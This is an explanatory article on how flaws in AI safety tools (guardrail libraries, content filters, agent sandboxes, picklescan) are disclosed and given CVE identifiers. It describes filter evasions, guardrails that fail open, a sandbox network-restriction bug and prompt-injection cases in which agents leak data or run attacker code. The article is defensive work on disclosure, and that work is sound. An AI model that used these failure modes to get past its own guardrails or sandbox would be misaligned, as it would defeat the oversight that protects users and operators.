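# Vulnerability disclosure and patching for AI safety tools

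## What AI safety tools do and the ways they fail

AI safety tools are programs that companies place around an AI model to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Like other software, they have flaws. In vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker, the maker repairs it, and the people who rely on the product learn that they need to update. Computer security specialists developed this practice for ordinary programs such as browsers and operating systems. It fits safety tools less well, partly because it is often unclear which of their failures count as flaws, and partly because a safety tool can stop working without anyone noticing.

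### Three kinds of tool

A language model by itself only produces text in response to text. Developers build applications that pass users' messages to the model and return its answers. An application that also lets the model run commands, edit files or contact websites is called an agent. Safety tools work at different points along this path.

A guardrail library is a software package that a developer adds to an application to check the model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Guardrails AI each publish one. NVIDIA's is NeMo Guardrails, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places where a developer can put a check, or "rail". The most common are input rails, which check the user's message before the model receives it, and output rails, which check the answer before the user reads it. Retrieval rails check documents that the application fetches to help the model answer, dialog rails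 keep a conversation on its permitted course, and execution rails check the model's calls to outside tools and the results. The developer decides which rails to switch on, so two products built on the same library can have very different protection.

A content filter is a classifier that blocks requests or answers it rates as harmful, and the model's provider usually runs it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifiers assign one of four severity levels, from safe to high, and the filter's configuration determines which levels it blocks. Optional yes-or-no classifiers check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Because the filter runs on the provider's side, the developer has no copy to inspect or update.

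An agent sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an AI agent can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that is off until the user turns it on. When it is on, the user's operating system enforces its limits on the shell commands that the model runs. By default, those commands can write to the project's working directory and a temporary folder, and they need approval to reach a new network domain. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules.

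The vendor who writes a tool, the developer who builds with it and the end user who relies on the result know very different amounts about it. The end user of a chatbot has probably never heard of the guardrail library inside. More than three parties can also be involved. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how Red Hat offers NVIDIA's library to its own customers as a service. A fix from NVIDIA may therefore have to pass through Red Hat and then Red Hat's customer before it protects the end user. With a sandbox there are often fewer parties, because the developer running the coding agent is also the person whose files are at risk.

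### Four kinds of failure

Safety tools fail in four ways, and each calls for a different response.

1. The tool itself gives an attacker a way in. Some versions of Guardrails AI's library could run an attacker's code on the machine of a user who loaded a malicious file, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024).
2. The tool has an implementation flaw, meaning a defect in its code or default settings that makes it behave differently from its stated policy. Anthropic's sandbox package did not properly restrict network access when the policy listed no permitted domains, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records.
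3. An evasion occurs: harmful content gets past a filter that is working as built. A classifier might pass a violent request, for instance, because the wording is unlike anything in its training data.
4. The control is not applied, meaning that a tool is in place, or advertised, but does not run on the traffic it was meant to check. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the customer's request completes without filtering.

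Implementation flaws can be small. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) examined 18 cases that the maintainers of 11 projects had already repaired. For each case, Liao tested the versions just before and just after the repair with a known marker that the tool's policy should catch, and recorded whether the check received the marker and, where the tool was supposed to act, whether it did. In a NeMo Guardrails case, the pattern detector found the marker and returned a positive result, but the library never connected that result to the decision to block. The output went through, and would have done so even with a better detector.

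In 14 of the 18 cases, the lost step affected enforcement, such as blocking content or stopping a tool call. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce, so they do not show how common the problem is. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later review of 300 recently closed changes found one new case.

Some of Liao's cases fit two of the headings above. For example, if a framework starts to accept images but the existing check reads only text, a defect in the code ("implementation flaw") has kept the check from running on traffic it was meant to cover ("control not applied").

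A control can also go unapplied even when the software has no defect. In the guardrail library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces, a check that fails to run reports no violation by default, and the application continues; developers must turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which covers the company's toolkit for building agents, warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Developers who have not read those pages will assume more protection than they have. Sometimes the protection does not exist at all. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a feature of the coding agent CodeWhale runs model-written code with no sandbox and no approval, although CodeWhale's documentation calls the feature "sandboxed".

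All of these are failures in the software around the model. A model weakness is a tendency of the model itself to behave badly, for example by following malicious instructions hidden in a web page it reads (prompt injection). Safety tools exist largely because models have such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives prompt injection as a reason for restricting file access, so that Claude can't change sensitive system files even if it follows hidden instructions. One incident can involve both a model weakness and a tool failure. If a jailbreak leads a model to write something dangerous and the text evades the output filter, both the model and the filter need repair, and the two teams responsible may work at different companies.

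When the filter is itself a model, the same failure can be both an evasion and a model weakness. Some of the checks in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* prompt a language model to decide whether an input should go through, and OpenAI's sample guardrail is a second model with a one-sentence instruction. A wrong verdict from such a checker is an evasion to the developer who installed it and a model weakness to whoever trained it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), which covers five guardrails built on language models, adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the text under review flipped a nontrivial share of their judgements. Every flip from "unsafe" to "safe" on harmful content is an evasion, even if nobody intended it, and it can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

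CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote some years ago in *Securing AI* that vulnerabilities are harder to identify precisely in machine-learning models than in ordinary code, because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. It also said that patches often fix only part of a vulnerability and either cost money or reduce performance. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), it is still an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are a separate class that needs its own disclosure policies.

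Liao's two measurements suggest a way to sort most failures in practice. If the content never reached the classifier, or the system didn't act on a correct verdict, the fault is in ordinary software, and a programmer can fix it. If the content reached the classifier but the verdict was wrong, the fault is in the classifier, and someone has to retrain it, change its threshold or accept the error.

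### The ordinary life of a software vulnerability

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The security community has developed this practice over three decades, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI.

Disclosure starts with a private report, in which the finder tells the vendor which product and version has the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. During the embargo that follows, both sides keep the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix. The vendor then releases the fix, normally as a new version of the product.

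Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each disclosed software vulnerability one identifier, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many CNAs are vendors covering their own products, while others are research firms, bug bounty companies and national response teams. The security company HiddenLayer, for example, assigned the identifier for the Guardrails AI flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA that has made an identifier public should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should list the fixed versions.

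The advisory is a notice to users of what is vulnerable, in which versions, and what they should do. A vendor that is also a CNA must publish this information where anyone can read it without logging in. The last step is the update. For installed software, it is the only step that protects users, and the vendor usually cannot install it for them.

Real cases do not always follow this order. The CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy, so the parties decide the length of an embargo themselves. A CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and update the record when one becomes available.

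A record usually has two more labels, a weakness type and a severity score. The weakness type comes from a list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Anthropic sandbox flaw as CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure". The severity score runs from 0 to 10 and comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vectra AI's *CVE explained* notes that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains this system. The score is based on several judgements, including whether an attack can be made over a network, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

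Those judgements can differ. OSV lists the Guardrails AI flaw at 7.8 under its CVE identifier, but at 8.8 on the same version of the scale in *GHSA-w392-75q8-vr67* (2024), a copy of GitHub's record. The two assessments differ on only one item, which is whether the attack comes over a network (GitHub's assessment) or is local (the other).

Few developers read advisories one at a time. Most run update tools that compare the packages and versions in a project with the records in a database and alert them to any matches. GitHub and GitLab each keep such a database. OSV collects machine-readable records on open-source software from other databases and links the different identifiers for the same flaw. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, and until recently it aimed to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE. After a surge in submissions, NIST restricted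 that work to CVEs that meet certain criteria. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the others will still appear in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled". NIST will also no longer routinely add its own score where the CNA has supplied one.

As a result, the CNA's own entry now matters more. If it is vague about affected versions, nobody may fill them in later. A content filter on a provider's servers also never appears in a project's list of packages, so an update tool can't match it to an entry.

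### What is different about safety tools

A guardrail that no longer blocks anything looks just like a working one that has found nothing to block, since most traffic is harmless. Ordinary vulnerabilities are silent too, but a browser with a security hole still does what its user wants, which is display web pages, while the failed guardrail no longer does its job at all.

Testing does not necessarily reveal whether a safety tool is working. Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the repaired cases, and the ordinary functional checks passed despite the faults. When the filter in Microsoft's service does not run, the service returns the unfiltered answer with the normal success code, and developers can tell only by looking for an error entry inside the response. Even a visible change can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 a customer from LG Electronics, posting on Microsoft's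 support forum as jaehyung1.lee, reported that the filter had begun to rate previously blocked content as less severe. The customer asked whether this was better accuracy, weaker protection or a temporary fault, which no one could determine from outside the service.

A product that has checks may not have adequate ones. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places in 40 open-source agents where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. At 82% of them, the program had checks both before and after the call, yet only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers had set for them. Meeting every requirement is a demanding standard, and AI agents derived the requirements, though human reviewers checked each step. Still, the team tried to trigger 60 weaknesses in running software and succeeded with 38.

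People also take more risk because they trust the tool. Anthropic introduced its sandbox so that Claude could work within set boundaries "instead of asking for permission for each action", and in one of the sandbox's two modes, most commands inside it run without a prompt. If the sandbox has a flaw, a command can then get past the boundary without the user being asked first. Under the regular permission rules, a user without the sandbox would at least have had the chance to refuse the command.

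## Whether a flaw in a safety tool qualifies for a CVE

A flaw in a safety tool gets a CVE identifier only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides that it is a vulnerability. CNAs decide this under the CVE Program's operational rules, whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules distinguish between what a CNA must, should and may do. Most of the rules that matter for safety tools are recommendations, so two CNAs can follow them in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw.

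### The test in the rules

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read private data, to alter data or a system without permission, or to stop the system working). The second is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Only a semicolon joins the two parts, so it isn't clear whether a flaw must meet both.

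Under rule 4.1.2, behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rule's examples of impact include more access for an attacker, less availability, and "another violation of security policy". Suppose a guardrail fails and a chatbot insults a customer, which the operator's policy forbids, but nobody has read private data or damaged a system. The violation can be enough if the policy is about security. The CNA must judge whether a ban on insults, or on instructions for making a weapon, is a security policy.

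The other rules work as a series of questions:

1. Has the vendor already decided that the flaw is a vulnerability? If so, other CNAs should agree (rule 4.1.1).
2. Is the problem a default setting? CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, including defaults that behave in surprising or poorly documented ways and those that allow direct exploitation. They may decide otherwise if the default is both consistently well documented and widely known. A well-documented change that an authorized user makes to the defaults should not count (4.1.3).
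3. Is it a way past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique? Then it should not count, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or there is a specific vulnerability in its implementation (4.1.6).
4. Have circumstances changed since the vendor built the product? Faster computers made some cryptographic algorithms insecure, and there are CVEs for their continued use. CNAs may treat other changes over time in the same way (4.1.13).
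5. Is an identifier called for? A CNA should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. It should also disclose the flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor or the CNA has to act or assess the risk (4.2.2).

Two further rules favor assignment. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud, on-premises, artificial intelligence or machine learning (4.2.3). A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the issue under one name (4.4.3). The rule on technology type dates from version 4.0. The CVE Program told CNAs when it announced that version in 2024 that nothing was automatically excluded.

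The rule on detection techniques is the most important one for content filters, and the CVE Board changed it in August. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* (May 2025), getting past a detector did not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". If a filter was sold as catching credit card numbers, missing them would have qualified, whatever the reason. Now the CNA has to consider why the filter missed them. The vendor's claims still matter somewhat, because the current rules list the violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters left to a CNA's judgment. The words "for example" also leave room for unlisted exceptions.

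The rules give CNAs no numerical threshold for "fundamentally ineffective". A filter that misses one violent request in fifty is imperfect, and one that misses nearly all of them presumably doesn't work, but a filter could fall anywhere in between.

### Applying the test to the four kinds of failure

A flaw in a safety tool most clearly qualifies for a CVE when it gives an attacker access to a user's system. The Guardrails AI flaw, which could let an attacker run code on a user's machine, would be a vulnerability in any product.

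Implementation flaws usually qualify too. Anthropic's sandbox package violated an explicit security policy when it failed to restrict network access even though the policy listed no permitted domains, and data could have left the machine as a result. The NeMo Guardrails case that Liao reproduced, in which the library did not act on its detector's positive result, is a little harder. This is an implementation defect, so the rule on imperfect detection does not apply, but the CNA must still find a security impact, which depends on what the developer used the detector for. The defect harms confidentiality if the detector was meant to keep personal data out of the answers, but probably has no security impact if it was meant to stop a shopping assistant from discussing a competitor. The library's maintainers can't know how every customer uses it, but some are likely to use it for security, and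 the rules favor assignment in doubtful cases, so it is better to assign a CVE.

Where a control was not applied, the answer depends on the reason:

- If a defect kept the check from running, the case is the same as any other implementation flaw.
- If an authorized user switched the check off, and the effect of doing so was well documented, there should be no CVE.
- If the check is off by default, as Claude Code's sandbox is, the documentation decides the matter. A CNA may decline when the default is well documented and widely known.

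The last condition is easy to overlook. OpenAI documents that its guardrail library reports no violation by default when a check fails to run, but documenting this behavior does not make it widely known. CodeWhale is a stronger candidate for a CVE because its documentation calls a feature "sandboxed" although the feature has no sandbox, which is hard to see as expected security behavior.

Evasions normally do not qualify, because any imperfect classifier will misread some unusually worded requests. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* reports flipped verdicts, which are a real weakness but fall well short of showing that the technique does not work at all. They might support a CVE if they had a specific cause, such as a guardrail that cut off long inputs before checking them. Under the rule on changes over time, a CNA could also decide that a once-adequate filtering method has become insecure against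 today's attackers, as happened with old encryption, though that would be a large judgment for a single CNA to make.

CNAs should not assign CVEs for flaws in products that were never publicly available, so even an obvious coding error in a safety filter that a bank builds for its own staff would not get one.

### When the vendor refuses

Anyone who wants a CVE identifier must first approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the vendor if the vendor is a CNA. OpenAI is one. According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic became one on July 28, 2026, covering the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Companies that make safety tools are therefore often the first to decide whether their own tools have a vulnerability.

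The next step after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. A public flaw goes to a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs, if the vendor has announced in advance that it won't assign an identifier, refuses within 72 hours, or doesn't answer within that time. The Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, must within 72 hours of learning of the refusal direct another CNA to assign an identifier. That may be a "CNA of last resort", which handles cases that nobody else will take.

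A finder who keeps a flaw secret, as coordinated disclosure requires, has less leverage over the vendor than one who publishes it. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, the August rules let a finder that is itself a CNA with suitable scope assign one without a dispute, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. If the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure. This is a particular problem for evasions, because the vendor's most likely reply is that no vulnerability exists.

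OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Its published policy also excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection. Jailbreaks and policy bypasses are outside the policy's scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through separate channels.

A CNA must not decide whether a flaw qualifies solely on the ground that the product runs in the cloud, and OpenAI's exclusion for servers comes close to doing that. OpenAI could answer that it excludes servers because customers have nothing to install when it repairs one. But the rules recommend disclosure where a flaw could cause significant harm, even if customers have nothing to do. The 2024 announcement made the same point but left each CNA to decide what significant harm means. The defense-in-depth exclusion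 is hard to apply to guardrails, because a guardrail usually is an extra layer around a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI distributes a guardrail library and could read its own policy as either including or excluding a defect in it.

A published exclusion counts as a refusal in advance, so a Root would have to rule on any public flaw that OpenAI had excluded. The Root would probably agree with OpenAI's exclusion of an ordinary filter evasion.

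If the tool's maker is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the CVE Program will not contact it to offer a right of refusal. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, an AI company that finds a flaw in such a maker's product can assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. It can't do this for products of vendors that are CNAs. Sometimes a flaw gets no identifier because every CNA thinks another one should assign it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe an experimental GitHub channel, "Dibs", for prominent public flaws in this situation.

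If a published record remains in dispute, the CNA must mark it as disputed and explain why. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1, the board discussed records that stay disputed permanently. One suggestion was for a group with several perspectives to make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both positions on the record and let readers judge.

### Picklescan and other detectors

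Picklescan looks for malicious code in AI model files. Developers often share models in Python's "pickle" format, which can run code as soon as a program loads the file. Picklescan inspects the file first and checks its contents against a list of dangerous functions. It has the same basic problem as guardrail libraries, content filters and sandboxes, because an attacker can look for something dangerous that the list leaves out.

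vuln.today's tracker page *Picklescan* lists 56 CVEs for picklescan, though a strict reading of the rule about imperfect detection would allow very few. An early example is *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response center. Versions before 0.0.21 did not treat a common Python tool as unsafe, so a malicious model could pass the scan. The flaw is classified as CWE-184, an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Another record, rated critical, followed in June 2026 because the list in versions before 1.0.4 omitted at least seven Python standard library modules.

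Some of the failures have causes other than gaps in the list. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) covers an error in how picklescan read the files, which also affected another scanner, modelscan, and the online scanners of Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Such an error fits the exception for a specific vulnerability in an implementation. A missing entry fits it less well, since nobody can write a complete list of everything dangerous.

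CNAs had reasons to assign identifiers anyway. Picklescan's maintainers publish advisories for these flaws, and other CNAs should accept a maker's own judgment. VulnCheck, a security company and outside CNA, cites one of those advisories in a picklescan record in GCVE, a European vulnerability database. The consequences are also plainly a security matter, because the attacker's code runs on the victim's computer. Each gap also has a specific fix, which is to add the missing entry and release a new version.

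CNAs should assign separate identifiers to flaws that a maintainer can fix independently, so one incomplete list can produce dozens of records. This rule partly explains picklescan's count of 56, so the count alone doesn't show that picklescan is far worse than a scanner with two records. GCVE lists two records of the same kind from December 2025 for Fickling, a similar tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, and one of them is explicitly for a missing detection.

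CNAs recorded detector evasions long before this. CIRCL's *CVE-2009-2543* (2009) covers modified archive files that got malware past several IBM security products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62002* (2025) covers a flaw in BullWall's ransomware detector, which could miss an attack that changed few files. The flaw got an identifier even though users could adjust the threshold themselves.

Classifiers that check prompts or model outputs do not seem to have a comparable series of records. The closest precedent is an older record, CVE-2019-20634, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses. It concerned a machine-learning system made by the email security company Proofpoint. An attacker could use the system's classification scores to build an imitation of the model, and the remedy was to reveal less information. By contrast, when the firm Skylight Cyber found a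 weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note, but no CVE followed.

Confirming that no CVE record exists for a prompt classifier is hard because identifying AI flaws in the CVE list is itself a research project. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to sort records into those about attacks on AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those unrelated to AI.

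CNAs probably treat picklescan differently from classifiers because its flaws are easier to repair. Its maintainers can identify the missing entry when it misses a file, but a classifier that misreads a request has no such entry to add, and retraining it on that request may not help with the next one. CNAs seem to give this difference more weight than the wording of the rule, which covers both kinds of imperfect detector.

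The picklescan records described here all predate the August 2026 wording, and the CVE Program does not apply rule changes to existing records. A CNA that took the new wording literally could reject the next entry found missing from picklescan's list of dangerous functions as an ordinary imperfection. Or it could conclude after dozens of failures that listing dangerous functions is fundamentally ineffective, and issue one record for the whole approach.

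### Prompt injection and CWE-1427

Prompt injection now has its own weakness type in the Common Weakness Enumeration, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The entry places the fault in the product that builds the prompt, which combines outside data with the developer's instructions in a way that leaves the model unable to tell them apart. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in 2024, and it draws partly on two submissions from 2023. According to its guidance, a different weakness type may suit jailbreaks and cases where the product used third-party sources it should not have trusted.

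In November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection. That is about half the number of CVE records for picklescan alone. Assigners choose the weakness type themselves, and some will have filed prompt injection flaws under an older category such as command injection, so the count doesn't include every such flaw that has a CVE.

Some records fit the definition of a vulnerability better than others. One in CIRCL's database describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, the software development platform, that could expose the contents of a private issue. This is a clear loss of confidentiality, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A record from November 2026 concerns REMS, an OpsTree monitoring product whose assistant could reveal its hidden instructions to logged-in users. That loss is smaller, and the flaw scores 5.3 out of 10 on the newest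 version of the CVSS scale. Another November record covers DeepSeek-Reasonix up to version 2.52.0 and includes advice to upgrade to 2.53.0.

In each of these cases the affected product is an application with version numbers, although the underlying weakness is a model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore. In October 2025 the CVE Program's AI Working Group presented the board with a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and it likewise stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. If a malicious instruction gets past a guardrail meant to catch prompt injection, any CVE will therefore tend to go to the application that acted on the instruction, and the guardrail's other users may never learn that it missed something.

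### The arguments for and against using CVEs

The basic argument for CVEs is that people need a shared name for a problem before they can deal with it together. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a solution to a naming problem. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable added that a record shows that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organization should fix it first. On this view, failures of safety tools can receive CVEs even though many are minor, because a minor flaw can have a name and a low score.

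A CVE also reaches people who don't read the vendor's blog. An update tool can alert a developer who installed a guardrail library a year ago and forgot about it. These alerts work less well now that NIST no longer adds details to every CVE record. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, but Security Magazine reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and are still rising.

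The CVE rules are technology-neutral, so a vendor can't declare everything involving AI exempt. A flaw also doesn't need a fix to receive a CVE, so the public record can inform users about flaws that remain unpatched. CSET argued that disclosures about machine learning should focus more on informing users, because vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch, and users then have to protect themselves.

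NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most developed argument against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an identifier would help users find and repair something specific to that model or only restate that all models are open to a known class of attack. It answers no to both in almost all cases. It compares a model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault is in the application that passed the query on. Its one exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track the poisoned file as a distinct object.

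This is a good argument about models, but it protects the makers of safety tools less than it might seem to. NVIDIA holds the surrounding software responsible for detecting or limiting hostile requests, which is a guardrail's job. By that reasoning, a defect in a guardrail library's code qualifies for a CVE. NVIDIA's argument about models still applies to a wrong verdict from the classifier inside the library, because the classifier is a model too. This division between faults in ordinary software and faults in the classifier is close to the one Liao's measurements suggest.

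Cattell and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is of little use, because everyone expects the filter to make mistakes. Even thousands of missed emails may only call for a routine update. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. This suggests a sensible standard for evasions of content filters, but it differs from the one in the CVE rules. A repeatable method may show that a filter is weak without showing that its technique is fundamentally ineffective.

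They also point out that most commercial models run on the provider's servers, where users can't see version numbers or reproduce a problem after it is fixed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a CVE record can identify a product by dates instead of versions and can carry a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. If a content filter let harmful answers through between two dates, customers could search their logs for that period, though they would lose the automatic alert.

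The most serious objection is that CVE may not cover some of the harms that flawed safety tools cause. A filter that misses racist abuse, or blocks harmless posts in one dialect far more than in another, may hurt people without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA could stretch "security policy" to cover such cases, but CNAs are mostly security teams, and there is no particular reason to think they would judge fairness well.

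### Separate systems for AI flaws

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure to deal with this. They added the term "flaw" alongside "vulnerability" and defined a flaw as any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The vendor would first publish an extended model card, a document stating what the model is for, what it is not for, and its known limits. People could then report behavior that departed from the card, and an automated process would help reproduce it. If the vendor and the finder disagreed, an independent panel would decide. Vendors could not avoid reports by writing a narrow card, because the scope would grow to include common uses they had not foreseen.

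For a content filter, such a card could state what the filter should block and how often it is likely to fail. Anyone who measured a much higher failure rate would then have a valid report, without having to show that an attacker had gained anything. But the authors concede that a vendor might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check, and that a report alleging bias may rest on a biased sample. They planned a pilot and a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on CVE.

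The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalog that assigns its own identifiers to AI system failures, including ethical and performance problems as well as security ones. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks, has a project called AIVSS that adapts CVSS scoring to AI agents. Neither is as widely used as CVE, and Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem?* that AI vulnerabilities still have no equivalent, internationally adopted standard. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Resilient Cyber argues for a standard severity score for jailbreaks.

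One practical argument for putting AI flaws into the existing system instead is that companies already have staff and software that process CVEs. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends making new standards for AI vulnerabilities part of established frameworks such as the CVE Program. Some people inside the program want it to settle its position soon. Its AI Working Group was already drafting one in January 2025, according to its board minutes, and at another meeting a board member warned that outside organizations might define the scope of CVE for AI if the program did not. The August 2026 rules have no separate section on AI, but they require the program to consider changing them if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue, a term that fairly describes a filter evasion.

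## Where to report a flaw and on what terms

Someone has to tell the people who can repair a flaw, whether or not it qualifies for a CVE. A finder can usually try five routes: the project's private advisory form, the vendor's security address, a bug bounty, a program for jailbreaks, and an outside coordinator. Most accept reports of coding errors in safety tools, but few accept reports of ways to evade a content filter. Some of those that do require the finder to keep the evasion secret indefinitely.

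Who needs to hear about a flaw depends on whose mistake it is. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives unfiltered answers. If the shop switched the filter off, only the shop can turn it back on. If a defect in a guardrail library kept the filter from running, the library's maintainers need to know. A customer can't see which happened, so the customer should write to the shop, whose developers can check their own settings before they contact the maintainers.

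### The project's form and the vendor's address

Many guardrail libraries and sandboxes are open-source projects on GitHub, where maintainers can turn on a private reporting form. The form creates a draft advisory, visible only to the finder and the maintainers, where they can discuss the flaw, prepare a fix and request a CVE identifier from GitHub. The maintainers can then publish the advisory and credit the finder, who is usually not paid. The form has fields for affected and fixed versions, so it suits implementation flaws but works poorly for evasions, where the tool misreads a request and there may be no fixed version to list. If the maintainers have not turned on the form, the finder should look for a security contact in the project's files and not post the details in the public issue tracker.

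Companies often list their security contact in a small text file, security.txt, at a standard place on their website. Anthropic's file links to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and to a form on HackerOne, which runs reporting programs for other companies. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internet-facing systems. Testers may not damage those systems, read other people's data, or do more than they need to prove the flaw exists. They may not tell anyone about the flaw until Anthropic gives written notice, though they may report a similar flaw to another vendor. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, to credit the finder if the finder agrees, and not to take legal action.

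The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their answers, but invites people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. Anthropic's bug bounty terms give a different address for the same purpose. *FLARE-AI* notes that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that many researchers did not know which one applied to their flaw or that the reporting routes existed.

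### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, checked how widely AI companies offer any of these routes. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. For each, they searched a directory of security.txt files, three bug bounty platforms, the web and the company's own site.

The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a program without payment, and the rest offered only an address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they point out that an ordinary finder would have had the same trouble. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

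The researchers then counted how often the policies that mention AI put particular flaws in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

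Vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security rule and often reject those that only produce bad text, a clear pattern though the numbers are small. Their most common reasons for rejection were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably.

The study has no separate category for safety tools, but most of their failures fit a category in the table. A sandbox that lets a command read forbidden files counts as unauthorized access, which no policy excluded. A vendor will probably treat evading a content filter as a jailbreak or as harmful output, so the finder's wording may matter. "The filter did not run, so one customer's personal data reached another customer" is likely to get a better reception than "I jailbroke the chatbot", even if both describe the same event.

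A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, a coding tool, had such a policy, yet the company patched a flaw in which a prompt injection could make its agent run an attacker's code. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several large vendors have changed their terms since.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays for valid reports, usually under stricter conditions than an unpaid program. The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's public bounty cover the company's infrastructure and code. A finder must supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports or false alarms written by an AI. Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope.

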